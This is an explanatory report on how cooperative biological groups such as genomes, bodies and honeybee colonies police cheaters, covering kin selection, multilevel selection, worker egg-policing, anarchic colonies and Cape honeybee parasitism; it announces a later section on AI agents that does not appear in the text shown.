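# How bodies, insect colonies and genomes police cheaters, and what this suggests for AI agents

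## What cheating and enforcement mean in biology

In evolutionary biology, a cheater is a member of a cooperative group that takes more than its share of the benefits, or contributes less than its share, at the expense of the rest. Genes cooperate in genomes, cells in bodies and insects in colonies, and in each of these groups a minority can gain by cheating. A honeybee worker can lay her own eggs instead of raising the queen's, a cell can keep dividing after the body has enough of its kind, and some genes disable sperm that do not carry them. Most such groups still hold together, largely because of enforcement, which means any trait that evolved, at least in part, to reduce selfish behaviour within a cooperative group.

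Biologists call it policing when other members of a group act against a cheater, as when worker insects eat another worker's egg or immune cells kill a tumour cell. Self-enforcement works inside the potential cheater, as when a cell with badly damaged DNA destroys itself before it can turn cancerous. In *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019) collected examples from genomes, cells, animal societies and partnerships between species. They found enforcement at every one of these levels, though they acknowledge that their survey covers only systems where someone had looked for it. Under their definition, worker bees that destroyed rivals' eggs purely to make room for their own would not be enforcing cooperation, even if the colony ran more smoothly as a by-product.

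### Cheating without intent

In everyday speech, a cheat knowingly breaks the rules, and some biologists dislike the word for that reason. Ghoul, Griffin and West (2013), in *Toward an evolutionary definition of cheating*, answered them with a definition that makes no reference to minds. A trait is cheating if it benefits its bearer and harms a cooperator, and if the benefit comes from exploiting the cooperation. Benefit and harm are measured in fitness, which is the expected number of offspring, with effects on relatives included. Biologists treat altruism the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, only the consequences for reproduction count, so a sterile worker ant is as altruistic as an animal can be, whether or not ants think.

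When iron is scarce, many bacteria release siderophores, molecules that scavenge iron and make it available to any cell nearby. A mutant that produces none still takes up the iron and saves the resources needed to make them. Leeks, West and Ghoul (2021), in *The evolution of cheating in viruses*, compare this to the public goods game in economics. Suppose ten players each hold one unit, and whatever they put into a common pot triples before everyone takes an equal share. If all ten contribute, each ends up with 3 units. If one player holds back, the pot grows to 27, the nine contributors get 2.7 each, and the one who held back has 3.7. This can happen in a population of microbes without any decisions, as long as variants differ in how much they contribute and those with more resources leave more descendants.

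Leeks and colleagues also give a test that compares how the suspected cheater and the cooperator grow separately and together. A cheater should grow more slowly than the cooperator when each is alone but outgrow it in the mixture, and the cooperator should do worse in the mixture than alone. A strain that merely grows poorly fails this test. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, a study of the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, applies the same distinction. It defines a strain that makes too few spores on its own as a defector, and as a cheater only if exploiting a partner gives it an advantage over that partner.

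Biologists disagree about how broadly to define cheating. Leeks and colleagues discuss and reject a narrower definition, under which a cheater must descend from cooperators. By that definition, a bird that lays an egg in the nest of another member of its own species is a cheater, while a cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other species' nests, is an ordinary parasite. The choice of definition makes little difference for cells in a body or bees in a hive, because they descend from cooperators.

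It is harder to say how often cheating happens in nature. *Cheaters must prosper* (2015), by a working group of 14 researchers, reviewed the literature on mutualisms, which are partnerships between species such as figs and the wasps that pollinate them. It found many poor partners but very little fitness data to show that any of them were cheaters. Emily Jones, who co-led the study, told UC Santa Barbara that to count as cheating, a behaviour has to help one partner and hurt the other. So a wasp that arrives without pollen may be unlucky rather than cheating.

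However, effective enforcement would also make cheating rare. Ågren and colleagues point out that the best enforcement is the hardest to see, since few individuals test it, so experimenters have to provoke it. In the superb fairy-wren, an Australian bird whose young are raised partly by helpers, researchers kept helpers from helping, and the breeding males punished them when they came back.

### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

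Helpers take on a disadvantage that others avoid, so natural selection ought to remove them. It does not if helping benefits the helper in return or if refusing brings a penalty. It may also keep them if the help goes to individuals who carry the same gene for helping, which relatives are more likely to do.

Relatedness, written *r*, is how much more likely two individuals are to share a gene than two drawn at random from the population. Suppose 10% of the bacteria in a pond carry some gene variant, but 55% of carriers' neighbours do. That is 45 percentage points above the pond's average, out of a possible 90, so *r* is 0.5. Clones have an *r* of 1 and random strangers an *r* of 0. In ordinary animals with two parents, full siblings have an *r* of 1/2 and full cousins 1/8.

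In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that selection favours helping when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the relatedness between helper and recipient, *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains, and *c* is the number the helper gives up. Suppose a bird gives up two chicks of its own to help at its sister's nest, and five more chicks survive there as a result. Full siblings have an *r* of 1/2, so *rb* is 2.5, which is more than 2, and a gene for this kind of helping spreads. First cousins have an *r* of 1/8, so the same help at a cousin's nest gives an *rb* of only 5/8, and the gene declines. It would spread only if the help saved more than 16 chicks. For strangers *r* is zero, so the gene declines however many chicks the help saves.

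The bird doesn't need to know any of this, or even recognise its sister. Feeding whatever chicks are in the nest is enough, provided they are usually kin. Cuckoos exploit this habit by laying their eggs in other birds' nests.

Hamilton's rule is hard to apply. *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (Allen, 2025) explains that nobody can measure *b* and *c* directly, because an animal's number of offspring depends on countless other events. Biologists usually fit a straight line to data on offspring and read *b* and *c* off its slopes. The result always agrees with whether the gene for helping spread, but only because the calculation already included the change in the gene's frequency. A straight line also misdescribes help that is beneficial up to a point and harmful beyond it. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) therefore adds terms for curved effects. With a squared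 term, the condition becomes *b*₁*r*₁ + *b*₂*r*₂ > *c*, where each kind of benefit has its own measure of relatedness. This version describes selection better but, like the fitted line, does not predict its outcome. For most purposes, the original rule is best used as a guide to what makes help evolve more easily, namely closer kinship and a smaller loss to the helper.

### Selection at two levels

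We can also do the calculation by following groups. For example, two groups might each have 100 individuals, with 10 cheaters in one and 90 in the other. Within each group, cheaters reproduce 10% faster than cooperators. But cooperation benefits everyone nearby, so a cooperator leaves 2 offspring in the mostly cooperative group and 1 in the mostly cheating group.

| | Cooperators, before and after | Cheaters, before and after | Cheaters' share, before and after |
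|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperative group | 90 → 180 | 10 → 22 | 10% → 10.9% |
| Mostly cheating group | 10 → 10 | 90 → 99 | 90% → 90.8% |
| Both together | 100 → 190 | 100 → 121 | 50% → 38.9% |

Cheaters became more common within each group but less common overall, because the cooperative group doubled while the other group barely grew. Selection acted at both levels, favoring cheaters within groups and cooperators between them.

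But the cooperators win only if cheaters are spread unevenly between the groups and the groups later break up and form again. If both groups had started with half cheaters, they would have grown equally, and the cheaters' share would have risen to 52.4% in each. If the cooperative group carried on by itself, cheaters would make up half of it after about 23 generations and nine-tenths after about 46. The biologist Richard Dawkins called this "subversion from within", and in the 1960s this problem led most biologists to conclude that selection between groups was too weak to explain much altruism.

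Later theorists showed that the newer versions of group selection are mathematically equivalent to Hamilton's approach in most if not all cases. This is because when groups differ from one another, members of the same group resemble each other. In the table, the average cheater lives in a group where 82% are cheaters, compared with 50% in the whole population. That difference is 32 points out of a possible 50, which gives an *r* of 0.64.

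Some cheaters spread within a host but not between hosts. Leeks and colleagues call viral cheats of this kind short-sighted, and most cancers fit the description too. Athena Aktipis, who studies cooperation at Arizona State University, writes in Scientific American's *How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It* that "cheating is not merely a metaphor for cancer", since tumour cells take resources from their neighbours and outgrow them. The tumour's success ends when the patient dies, and evolution cannot plan ahead to prevent that.

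### From genes to colonies

Much of the complexity of life came from groups that controlled this problem. Okasha (2009), in *Units and levels of selection*, describes the major evolutionary transitions as occasions when units that could survive and reproduce alone merged into a larger whole. Replicating molecules joined into genomes, some bacteria began living inside other cells and became mitochondria, single cells formed bodies, and insects formed colonies. During such a transition, selection can act on the parts and the whole at once, as in the table.

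The biologist David Queller, in *Liberté, egalité, fraternité*, divides these mergers into fraternal and egalitarian ones. Fraternal groups consist of relatives, such as the cells of a body or the bees of a colony. Their members are alike and interchangeable, and their early advantage is scale. Kinship restrains conflict, and some members can give up reproduction because their kin reproduce for them. Egalitarian groups consist of non-relatives, such as the different genes on a chromosome, or a cell's nucleus and its mitochondria. The partners do different jobs from the outset, and each has to keep reproducing because no other partner can pass on its genes. Mutual dependence restrains conflict between them.

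Bodies have an especially strong form of kinship. Nearly every animal starts as one fertilised egg, a single-cell bottleneck that makes all its cells near-identical copies, so that a liver cell loses almost nothing in genetic terms by dying childless. The bottleneck also sorts cheaters: a mutant cell that gets through it founds a body made wholly of mutants, with no cooperators left to exploit. Experiments on social amoebae support the general point, since close kinship keeps their cheaters in check, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Do cheaters have an evolutionary advantage?*

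Neither kinship nor mutual dependence is enough to prevent conflict. Cells mutate as a body grows, so their relatedness falls below 1. Many insect queens mate with several males, which makes their daughters less closely related. Genes in one genome depend on the same body, but sex puts them into new combinations every generation, and a gene can harm its present carrier and still spread. Ågren and colleagues add that sharing a carrier does not prevent conflict, but it does give the other genes a shared interest in protecting that carrier.

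Policing takes effort that an enforcer could use for its own reproduction, so it needs an explanation just as helping does. Part of the explanation is that policing can require a much smaller sacrifice. Suppose an insect has an *r* of 1/4 to the nestmates it might help. Selection favours giving up two offspring for them only if they gain more than eight. Destroying a rival's egg might reduce the insect's own reproduction by a hundredth of an offspring, so selection favours it once the same nestmates gain more than 0.04. Selection can therefore favour enforcement in groups where it would never favour much voluntary sacrifice, a result that Ågren and colleagues also get from several of their formal models. Enforcers may also benefit directly. The bobtail squid takes in its glowing bacteria afresh each generation and is unrelated to them, but it uses their light to hunt and hide. It has several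 mechanisms that favour the right species and get it to shine, and these seem to eliminate nearly all selfishness among the bacteria.

This report covers the four settings in which researchers have studied enforcement most closely, with experiments as well as models. They differ in how related the members are and who does the enforcing, the two things that ought to matter most. Honeybee colonies are loosely related families in which the workers police each other. Social amoebae and myxobacteria are microbes that live as separate cells and gather into a group when food runs out, so they can lack the bottleneck that protects animals. Animal bodies use both self-enforcement and policing against cancer, in which cheaters arise by mutation among near-clones. Selfish genes, which cheat at inheritance, are the egalitarian case, where kinship doesn't help at all. AI agents, programs that carry out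 tasks with little supervision, now also work in groups. The report discusses them last because the comparison depends on the details of the other four cases.

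## How honeybee workers destroy one another's eggs

A honeybee colony in summer has one queen, tens of thousands of workers, who are her daughters, and some males, called drones. Workers cannot mate, but they have working ovaries and can still produce sons. In bees, wasps and ants, a fertilised egg normally becomes a female and an unfertilised egg becomes a male, who has a single set of chromosomes and no father. If a colony loses its queen and cannot raise another, its workers often begin laying in large numbers and rear several thousand drones before the colony dies out, according to Wegener, Lorenz and Bienefeld (2009), in *Differences between queen- and worker-laid male eggs of the honey bee*.

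While the queen is alive, only about one drone in a thousand is a worker's son, a figure quoted in *Worker policing in the honeybee* (Ratnieks and Visscher, 1989). Some workers do lay eggs, but other workers eat them. Biologists once thought that workers' sons were rare because the queen's scent suppressed workers' ovaries, or because workers held back from laying, which would reduce the colony's labour. Both effects may keep many workers from laying.

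### Brothers and nephews

A colony can feed only so many drones, so a worker's son tends to grow up in place of one of the queen's. Whether the other workers lose by this depends on how closely they are related to each of the two drones. If one gene is picked at random from a worker, there is a 1/2 chance that she got it from the queen and a 1/2 chance that she got it from her father. Her relatedness to a drone is the chance that he has inherited that same gene.

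Her own son receives one of her two copies at random, so her relatedness to him is 1/2.

A worker's brother, the queen's son, gets all his genes from the queen, so he can share only the half of the worker's genes that also came from her. The queen has two copies of each gene, and there is a 1/2 chance that she passed the same one to both offspring. The chance that the brother shares a given gene with the worker is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

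A sister's son can have the gene by two routes. The first runs through the queen: the worker got the gene from her (1/2), the sister got the same copy (1/2), and the sister passed it to her son (1/2), which makes 1/8. The second runs through the father and exists only if the two sisters share one. A drone has just one copy of each gene to give, so all his daughters receive it. The worker got the gene from him (1/2), her full sister certainly has it too, and the sister passed it on (1/2), which adds 1/4. A worker's relatedness is therefore 3/8 to a full sister's son and 1/8 to a half-sister's son. If the queen mated with *k* males who fathered equal shares of the workers, one sister in *k* is a full sister, and the average relatedness to a sister's son is

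1/8 + 1/(4*k*).

A queen's mates rarely father equal shares of her workers, so biologists use the effective number of mates, which is the number of males fathering equal shares that would give two workers the same chance of having the same father as in the actual colony.

| Queen's effective mates | Average relatedness to a sister's son | Relatedness to the queen's son | Males that relatedness favours rearing |
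|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.25 | Sisters' sons |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Neither |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | The queen's sons |

In 1988 the biologist Francis Ratnieks argued from this comparison that workers should stop one another from reproducing when the queen has mated with more than two males. Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20. With ten effective mates, a worker who destroys a sister's egg and leaves room for one of the queen's raises her relatedness to the drone that is reared from 0.15 to 0.25. She is more closely related to her own son, at 0.5. Selection therefore favours workers who lay when they can and destroy the eggs that other workers lay. If all workers do this, very few of their sons survive.

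Some sources use figures twice as large. For a queen who mated once, lecture slides from the University of Sussex give a worker's relatedness as 1 to her own son, 0.75 to other workers' sons and 0.5 to the queen's sons. These figures are the chance that the worker carries a given gene from the drone, rather than the chance that the drone carries a given gene from the worker. The figure for her own son is 1 because all his genes came from her. Both scales give the same order and the same switch at two mates.

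To favour brothers over nephews, a worker only has to remove eggs that the queen did not lay. In principle she would do better still by sparing her full sisters' eggs, to which she is related by 0.375, and destroying only those of half-sisters. To do that, she would have to tell the daughters of different fathers apart. Châline (2004), in *Reproductive conflict in the honey bee*, looked for such favouritism in a different setting, where workers keep young queens shut in their cells, and found none.

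### Eggs that workers remove

Ratnieks and Visscher tested the prediction in 1989 by giving colonies male eggs laid by queens and by workers. Workers discriminated strongly against the worker-laid eggs, and fewer than one in a hundred of these survived to develop. Workers treated the two kinds of larvae alike, so a worker's offspring was safe once it hatched, after three days.

This showed what workers do with eggs that an experimenter gives them, but not that workers lay eggs in an ordinary colony with a queen. Ratnieks later found worker-laid eggs in a part of the hive that the queen could not reach, but workers cut off from their queen may receive less of her scent and behave as if she were failing. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, therefore looked for worker-laid eggs in four full-sized colonies where the queen and workers could go anywhere in the hive.

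Visscher used an enzyme called malate dehydrogenase to tell workers' eggs from the queen's. For about a day after laying, a honeybee egg contains only its mother's version of the enzyme. He chose colonies in which the queen had a rare version and had mated mostly with males carrying other versions, so all or most of the workers had a version she lacked. An egg containing that version could not be hers. He put empty drone comb into the middle of each brood nest, where the colony rears its young, and collected the eggs every two hours during the day or after 16 hours overnight.

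In the two-hour collections, 8 of 413 eggs had an enzyme type that ruled out the queen as their mother, compared with 4 of 1,549 in the overnight collections. In two of the colonies, about a third of the workers had the queen's enzyme type, so the test could not tell their eggs from hers. After correcting for this, Visscher estimated that workers had laid 2.75% of the eggs in the two-hour collections and 0.29% in the overnight ones. Fewer of the workers' eggs remained when eggs had been in the comb longer.

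To find out how many workers' eggs had disappeared before he looked, Visscher measured the rate of removal. He placed 92 worker-laid eggs from a queenless colony into two of his colonies and counted the survivors every 15 minutes for two hours. They vanished at about 2.6% a minute, so that half were gone in less than half an hour. If eggs arrive steadily over a period of *T* minutes and workers remove them at a rate *r*, the fraction still there at the end is

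(1 − *e*^(−*rT*)) / (*rT*).

For two hours this gives about 31%, and for 16 hours about 4%. Dividing 2.75% by 31% and 0.29% by 4% gives two roughly matching estimates, 9% and 7%, of the share of male eggs that workers lay in the first place. The best fit to both was 7.4%, but anything from about 4% to 14% was consistent with the data. The range is wide because the estimate depends on 12 eggs.

A small number of workers must lay these eggs. Visscher dissected 3,176 workers from three other colonies and found that 96.5% had completely undeveloped ovaries and none had a full-sized egg. Ratnieks had found two workers with full-sized eggs among about 10,000. Visscher calculated that fewer than 0.01% of workers, or at most four in a colony of 40,000, could lay all the worker eggs. These workers may also hide their eggs among the queen's. Nearly every comb that contained eggs contained many, and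 the only time Visscher found an egg by itself, a worker had laid it. He suggests that isolated eggs may also be rare because workers remove them before anyone can count them.

Workers keep laying eggs even though this almost never succeeds, which Visscher calls a stalemate. They may do so because laying has little downside for them, but he points out that nobody had measured this. Laying workers might do less of the colony's work, and workers also attack nestmates whose ovaries are developing.

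### How bees may tell the eggs apart

Ratnieks suggested that the queen marks her eggs with a pheromone, a chemical signal, and that workers destroy eggs without it. The pheromone may come from the Dufour's gland, which lies near the sting and in queens produces characteristic compounds called esters. Some support comes from rare colonies where many workers' eggs escape removal. These eggs carry high levels of queen-like esters, according to *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* (2020), a study of wasps that also discusses honeybees.

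Still, the mark's identity remains uncertain. *Ant Queen Egg-Marking Signals* (2009), summarising the honeybee work, reports that researchers had suggested the esters but had not conclusively identified any signal. It adds that hydrocarbons, the waxy compounds many insects use to recognise nestmates, seemed to matter little. *Similar policing rates of eggs laid by virgin and mated honey-bee queens* reports that workers accept the eggs of virgin queens as readily as those of mated queens, so the mark cannot be something a queen gets from males or produces only after mating.

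Workers seem to remove one another's eggs more slowly as the eggs get older. At the rate Visscher measured, a worker-laid egg's chance of surviving the full three days would be about 10⁻⁴⁸, and no worker would have a son. Since about one drone in a thousand is a worker's son, removal must slow down. The difference between queen-laid and worker-laid eggs may fade, some workers' eggs may be more acceptable from the start, or workers may be less choosy about older eggs. Visscher's data cover only the first 16 hours, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

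Workers usually stop destroying eggs when their colony permanently loses its queen, and they rear a last batch of males. The calculation above would predict this, since there are no more brothers to rear and rearing nephews still passes on some of the workers' genes. Châline studied a colony in which policing continued after the queen was lost. Many of its workers developed their ovaries and laid, but the colony reared none of the eggs and died without producing any males.

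More recent work on ants suggests that experience affects which eggs workers accept. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* (2024) describes groups of carpenter ant workers that researchers kept without a queen and supplied with queen-laid eggs, worker-laid eggs or none. At the start, no more than 4% of worker-laid eggs survived a day in any group. After nine weeks, 76.7% survived in the groups that had lived with worker-laid eggs, compared with 24.0% in the groups given queen-laid eggs and 17.9% in those given none. Survival rose somewhat even without any eggs to learn from, but most of the increase came from familiarity with worker-laid eggs. Honeybee workers live only about six weeks in summer, so they may not learn in the same way.

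### Are workers only clearing out dead eggs?

Pirk, Neumann and colleagues (2004) offered a rival explanation in *Egg viability and worker policing in honey bees*. They argued that workers' eggs are much less likely to hatch, so bees need only tell dead eggs from live ones, without relying on a mark from the queen. They put combs of eggs in the brood nests of strong colonies, enclosed in wire mesh to keep bees out. In these combs, 81.0% of the queen-laid eggs hatched, compared with 22.8% of the worker-laid eggs.

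Much depends on this dispute. If bees were only throwing out dead eggs, the best-known example of policing in animals would be mere housekeeping.

Even if Pirk and colleagues' hatching rates are right, low viability alone could not explain why so few adult drones are workers' sons. If workers lay 7.4% of the male eggs, as Visscher estimated, and bees remove only the eggs that would have failed anyway, about 2.2% of hatching males would be workers' sons, more than 20 times the proportion among adult drones. Low viability also makes the speed of removal hard to explain. If 22.8% of worker-laid eggs were sound and bees spared those, at least that share of the eggs Visscher planted should have remained after his two-hour counts, but his fitted curve leaves about 4%. These comparisons combine results from different colonies, and eggs of one strain may hatch better than those of another, but the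 gap is large.

Madeleine Beekman and Benjamin Oldroyd tested the idea in 2005. They killed eggs with carbon dioxide and compared how fast workers removed them and untreated eggs, most of which were alive. If workers were looking for dead eggs, they should have removed the killed ones faster, but they did not. Wegener and colleagues regard this as a refutation. However, an egg killed by gas might lack some sign given off by an egg that dies on its own, so the viability explanation remains possible but unlikely.

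Beekman and Oldroyd also found that worker-laid eggs hatched slightly better than queen-laid ones, whereas Ratnieks and Visscher had found no difference and another group had found, like Pirk and colleagues, that workers' eggs hatched less well. Wegener and colleagues suspected that humidity explained the disagreement. They incubated 1,080 eggs from three pairs of colonies at relative humidities of 30%, 75% and 99%. Among eggs left in their original comb, the queen's hatched better at 30%, but the difference was not significant at the two higher levels. This fits the earlier results, since Ratnieks and Visscher had kept their eggs beside wet cotton and the other group had used air at 50%.

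Humidity between the combs at the centre of a brood nest is usually around 40%, which supports Pirk and colleagues' findings. But drone cells are usually at the edge, where the air is slightly damper, and workers sometimes put drops of water on the walls of cells that contain eggs. Two other researchers, using a method similar to the mesh enclosures, found that 60% of worker-laid eggs hatched. Wegener and colleagues concluded that it was too early to say whether the two kinds of egg hatch equally well in a real hive. The worker-laid eggs in their study came from queenless colonies, and may differ from the few eggs that workers lay alongside a queen.

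Their experiments also suggest a cue that would fall between the two explanations. Workers' eggs dry out more easily than the queen's, and bees might notice a drying egg even if it would have hatched. Nobody had tested this idea when they proposed it.

Relatedness may not be the only reason policing evolved. In *Nepotism and brood reliability in the suppression of worker reproduction* (2006), Peter Nonacs pointed out that if workers' eggs are less reliable, replacing them saves the colony time and food however closely the workers are related to the males. A worker that uses a queen's mark to choose eggs could therefore both raise closer relatives and save the colony time and food. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* calls these the relatedness and efficiency hypotheses and says biologists have largely neglected the second. Honeybees alone are of little help in separating the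 two, because both predict that workers will destroy worker-laid eggs. Better evidence comes from comparing species whose queens mate once with species whose queens mate many times.

### The cost of mistakes

Workers also destroy some of the queen's eggs. In the early transfer experiments, they killed about 98% of the worker-laid eggs and about 50% of the queen-laid ones, according to *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* (2014). Half the queen's eggs would be a lot to lose just to keep out a few nephews. However, the experimenters had moved the eggs with forceps, mostly into colonies unrelated to the queen that laid them. The handling may have affected the results, since Wegener and colleagues found that eggs they moved with forceps hatched less often than eggs they left alone.

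The 2014 study measured losses among queen-laid eggs that researchers had not handled. Over two days of the three-day egg stage, workers removed 9.6% of the eggs in drone cells, the larger cells where colonies rear males, and 4.1% of the eggs in the smaller worker cells. Within three days, the queen had laid new eggs in 85% of the emptied drone cells and 61% of the emptied worker cells.

Even a fairly low error rate produces many errors when cheating is rare. If workers laid 74 of 1,000 male eggs and bees removed 98% of those, they would destroy 73. If they also removed 9.6% of the queen's 926, they would destroy another 89, so more than half of the eggs they ate would be the queen's. At the 50% error rate of the early experiments, they would eat more than six of her eggs for each worker's egg. These figures come from different colonies, and the 9.6% leaves out a day of the egg stage, so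 the true number of queen's eggs destroyed could be somewhat higher.

This does the colony little harm because an egg takes few resources to produce. At the height of the season a queen may lay 1,500 or more a day, and the colony uses most of the resources needed to raise a drone later, when workers feed him as a larva. In the example above, the queen would refill all but about 13 of the 89 cells within three days. The colony loses a little time on each cell, but almost no food.

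Workers may also be more careful about removing eggs where other workers rarely lay. Châline found that they removed eggs at lower rates from worker cells, where workers do not normally lay, and suggested that this reduces the number of queen-laid eggs lost by mistake. The 2014 figures fit his suggestion, with less than half as many errors in worker cells as in drone cells. Châline also found that colonies differ greatly in how strictly workers police, even among normal colonies with a queen.

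## Honeybees that evade policing: anarchic colonies and the Cape bee

In a very few honeybee colonies, which biologists call anarchic, policing fails while the queen is healthy and laying, and workers rear large numbers of one another's sons. Benjamin Oldroyd and colleagues reported the first one, from Australia, in 1994. Most of its males were workers' sons, and workers that shared one father had produced 98% of those, according to *Anarchy in the UK* (Châline, Ratnieks and Burke, 2002). In a second Australian colony, workers that shared one father had produced between 84% and 92% of the workers' sons.

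Anarchy is fairly easy to spot in a managed hive. Many beekeepers fit a queen excluder, a grid that lets workers through but stops the larger queen, so male brood above the grid suggests that workers have been laying there. In April 1999 a novice beekeeper in Widnes, England, found brood above the excluder and asked an internet newsgroup about it. Ratnieks visited and found hundreds of male larvae and pupae above the grid and a healthy queen below it. In 18 years he had inspected more than 1,000 colonies with excluders and seen only one other like this. Estimates of how common anarchy is range from one colony in 1,000 to one in 10,000.

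Workers might instead have carried the queen's eggs up through the grid, so Châline and colleagues used DNA to identify the mothers. A queen's son has only the queen's genes. A worker's son gets about half of his from his mother's father, one of the drones that mated with the queen. At any DNA marker where that drone differed from the queen, a worker's son has a 1/2 chance of showing it. With *l* such markers, the chance of recognising him is

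1 − (1/2)^*l*.

Depending on the drone, between 4 and 11 of the 17 markers were useful, which was enough to recognise 99.2% of workers' sons on average. Of 96 males from above the excluder, 95 were certainly workers' sons, and the last was probably one that the test missed. Of 24 males from below it, where the queen could lay, 11 were workers' sons, so workers were reproducing there too.

### Who gains from anarchy

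A worker is related by 3/8 to a full sister's son and by 1/8 to a half-sister's. Call the workers who share a father a patriline. If a worker's own patriline produces a share *p* of the workers' sons, her average relatedness to all of those sons is

1/8 + *p*/4.

A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/4, so she is more closely related to the workers' sons only if her patriline produces more than half of them. In the first Australian colony, the laying patriline produced 98% of the workers' sons, so its members' average relatedness to those sons was about 0.37. They gained from anarchy, while all the other workers lost.

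In the Widnes colony, by contrast, at least 19 workers had laid the eggs, and they came from at least 8 of the colony's 16 patrilines. The most successful patriline made up only 2% of the workers sampled but produced 36% of the sons that could be matched to a patriline. Even so, its members had an average relatedness of only 0.215 to the workers' sons, which is lower than their relatedness to the queen's sons would have been.

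No single worker could bring that about by not laying, because another worker's egg might well take the cell. Within the colony, workers that laid still did better than workers that did not, the same dilemma as in the public goods game.

### How anarchic workers' eggs survive

Researchers in Sydney bred a line of anarchic bees by repeated selection until workers' eggs produced all or nearly all the males in its colonies. Up to 41% of the line's 14-day-old workers have active ovaries, compared with hardly any in ordinary colonies with a queen.

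These workers also need their eggs to survive. Oldroyd and Ratnieks (2000), in *Evolution of worker sterility in honey-bees (Apis mellifera)*, compared eggs laid by queens, by anarchic workers, and by ordinary workers from queenless colonies. They put all three kinds into normal and anarchic colonies, each with a queen. Few of the ordinary workers' eggs lasted more than two hours. The anarchic workers' eggs lasted much longer, and in some trials they survived as well as the queens'. Anarchic colonies were also generally less strict towards eggs from either kind of worker. Policing was therefore weaker in anarchic colonies both because the eggs were harder to tell from a queen's and because the workers were less inclined to remove them.

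Anarchic workers seem to copy the queen's chemistry. *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* reports that, besides the queen-like esters on their eggs, these workers make more of a queen pheromone in the glands near their jaws. The esters presumably help protect the eggs, though they may be only part of how the queen marks her eggs.

The protection also depends on the state of the colony. Experimenters split anarchic colonies in two and left one half without a queen or young brood. Ordinary colonies removed eggs from that half almost as fast as they removed ordinary workers' eggs, but they removed eggs from the half with a queen much more slowly. Workers without a queen may lay so many eggs that they don't have enough of the mark for all of them, or they may never start making it. The experiment could not show which explanation is right.

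### Why anarchy stays rare

Anarchic colonies are rare, even though an anarchic worker has sons when other workers have none, and those sons can father queens and workers that carry the trait. Part of the reason is that anarchic bees do less for the colony. Dampney, Barron and Oldroyd (2004), in *Measuring the cost of worker reproduction in honeybees*, placed anarchic and ordinary workers together in foster colonies and found that the anarchic workers worked slightly less. Dampney and colleagues offer this as only a partial explanation for the rarity of anarchic colonies.

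Châline and colleagues also compare a gene for anarchy to a selfish genetic element, which spreads at the expense of its carrier, except that here the harm falls on the whole colony. Once several patrilines are laying, even the laying workers are less related to the colony's males than they would be if the queen had produced all the males. Selection should then favour genes elsewhere in the genome that restore worker sterility. This argument fits the Widnes colony but is less convincing for the Australian ones, where a single patriline did gain. Châline and colleagues still call the rarity of anarchy a puzzle.

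In some species, chemistry may also make policing harder to evade. In the common wasp, a single hormone seems to control both a worker's fertility and the queen-like mark on her eggs. A worker that made her eggs more acceptable might therefore also smell more fertile, making her easier to detect.

### Workers that lay daughters

The Cape honeybee, a subspecies from the far south of South Africa, has a much more dangerous way around policing. When workers of other subspecies lay unfertilised eggs, more than 99% develop into males. In Cape workers, more than 99% of these eggs develop into females, according to *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees* (2016).

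When an egg forms, two cell divisions normally split the mother's paired chromosomes into four single sets. Three are lost, and the fourth either develops into a male or joins with a sperm to make a female. In Cape workers, two of the four sets fuse, as if one were a sperm, as Oldroyd, Aamidor and colleagues (2018) explain in *Viable Triploid Honey Bees (Apis mellifera capensis) Are Reliably Produced in the Progeny of CO2 Narcotised Queens*. The resulting daughter has two sets of chromosomes, both from her mother, and is nearly a clone, though some shuffling of genes still happens before the sets separate.

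A female egg, including one laid by a Cape worker, can become a queen if workers feed the larva the diet of a queen. The Cape worker can then be "genetically reincarnated" as the next queen, as Oldroyd put it in the University of Sydney's *virgin birth has scientists buzzing* (2020). When a colony loses its queen, its workers fight over who will be the mother of the new one. Cape workers' ability to produce queens may have evolved because it rescues colonies. The Cape is very windy and its weather changes suddenly, so young queens may often fail to return from their mating flights. A Cape colony can then raise a new queen from a worker's egg, whereas other honeybees would rear a last batch of drones and die out.

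It also removes the relatedness argument for policing. A sister's cloned daughter has the sister's genes, so a worker is as closely related to her as to the sister herself. In a colony whose queen has ten effective mates, a worker's average relatedness is 0.30 both to the queen's daughters, who are her sisters, and to her sisters' cloned daughters, so she gains nothing by replacing one with the other. But her relatedness to her own cloned daughters is almost 1.

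Policing should therefore disappear in Cape colonies, but it has only partly done so. Beekman, Good and colleagues (2002), in *A non-policing honey bee colony (Apis mellifera capensis)*, moved worker-laid and queen-laid eggs into three Cape colonies with queens, and one of the three did not remove the workers' eggs. Pirk, Neumann and Hepburn (2002), in *Egg laying and egg removal by workers are positively correlated in queenright Cape honeybee colonies*, tested 240 eggs of each kind and found that Cape workers removed worker-laid eggs faster than queen-laid ones. Relatedness cannot explain this removal. Cape bees may have inherited the habit from ancestors whose workers laid only males, or removing workers' eggs may help the colony for some other reason, as the efficiency hypothesis proposes.

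### The search for the gene

Crosses between Cape bees and other honeybees suggested long ago that a single gene determines whether a worker lays daughters or sons. Researchers still disagree about which gene. An early candidate, *gemini*, affects worker reproduction generally, but later work showed that it does not determine the sex of workers' offspring.

Aumer, Stolle and colleagues (2019), in *A Single SNP Turns a Social Honey Bee (Apis mellifera) Worker into a Selfish Parasite*, studied workers from one naturally mated Cape queen. They compared 21 workers that laid daughters with 21 that laid sons at more than seven million points in the genome. Only one region, on chromosome 1, clearly separated the two groups. Within it, they found one protein-altering change to a single DNA letter that was present in one copy in every daughter-laying worker and absent from all the son-laying workers.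 Four parasitic Cape bees from north-eastern South Africa also had one copy.

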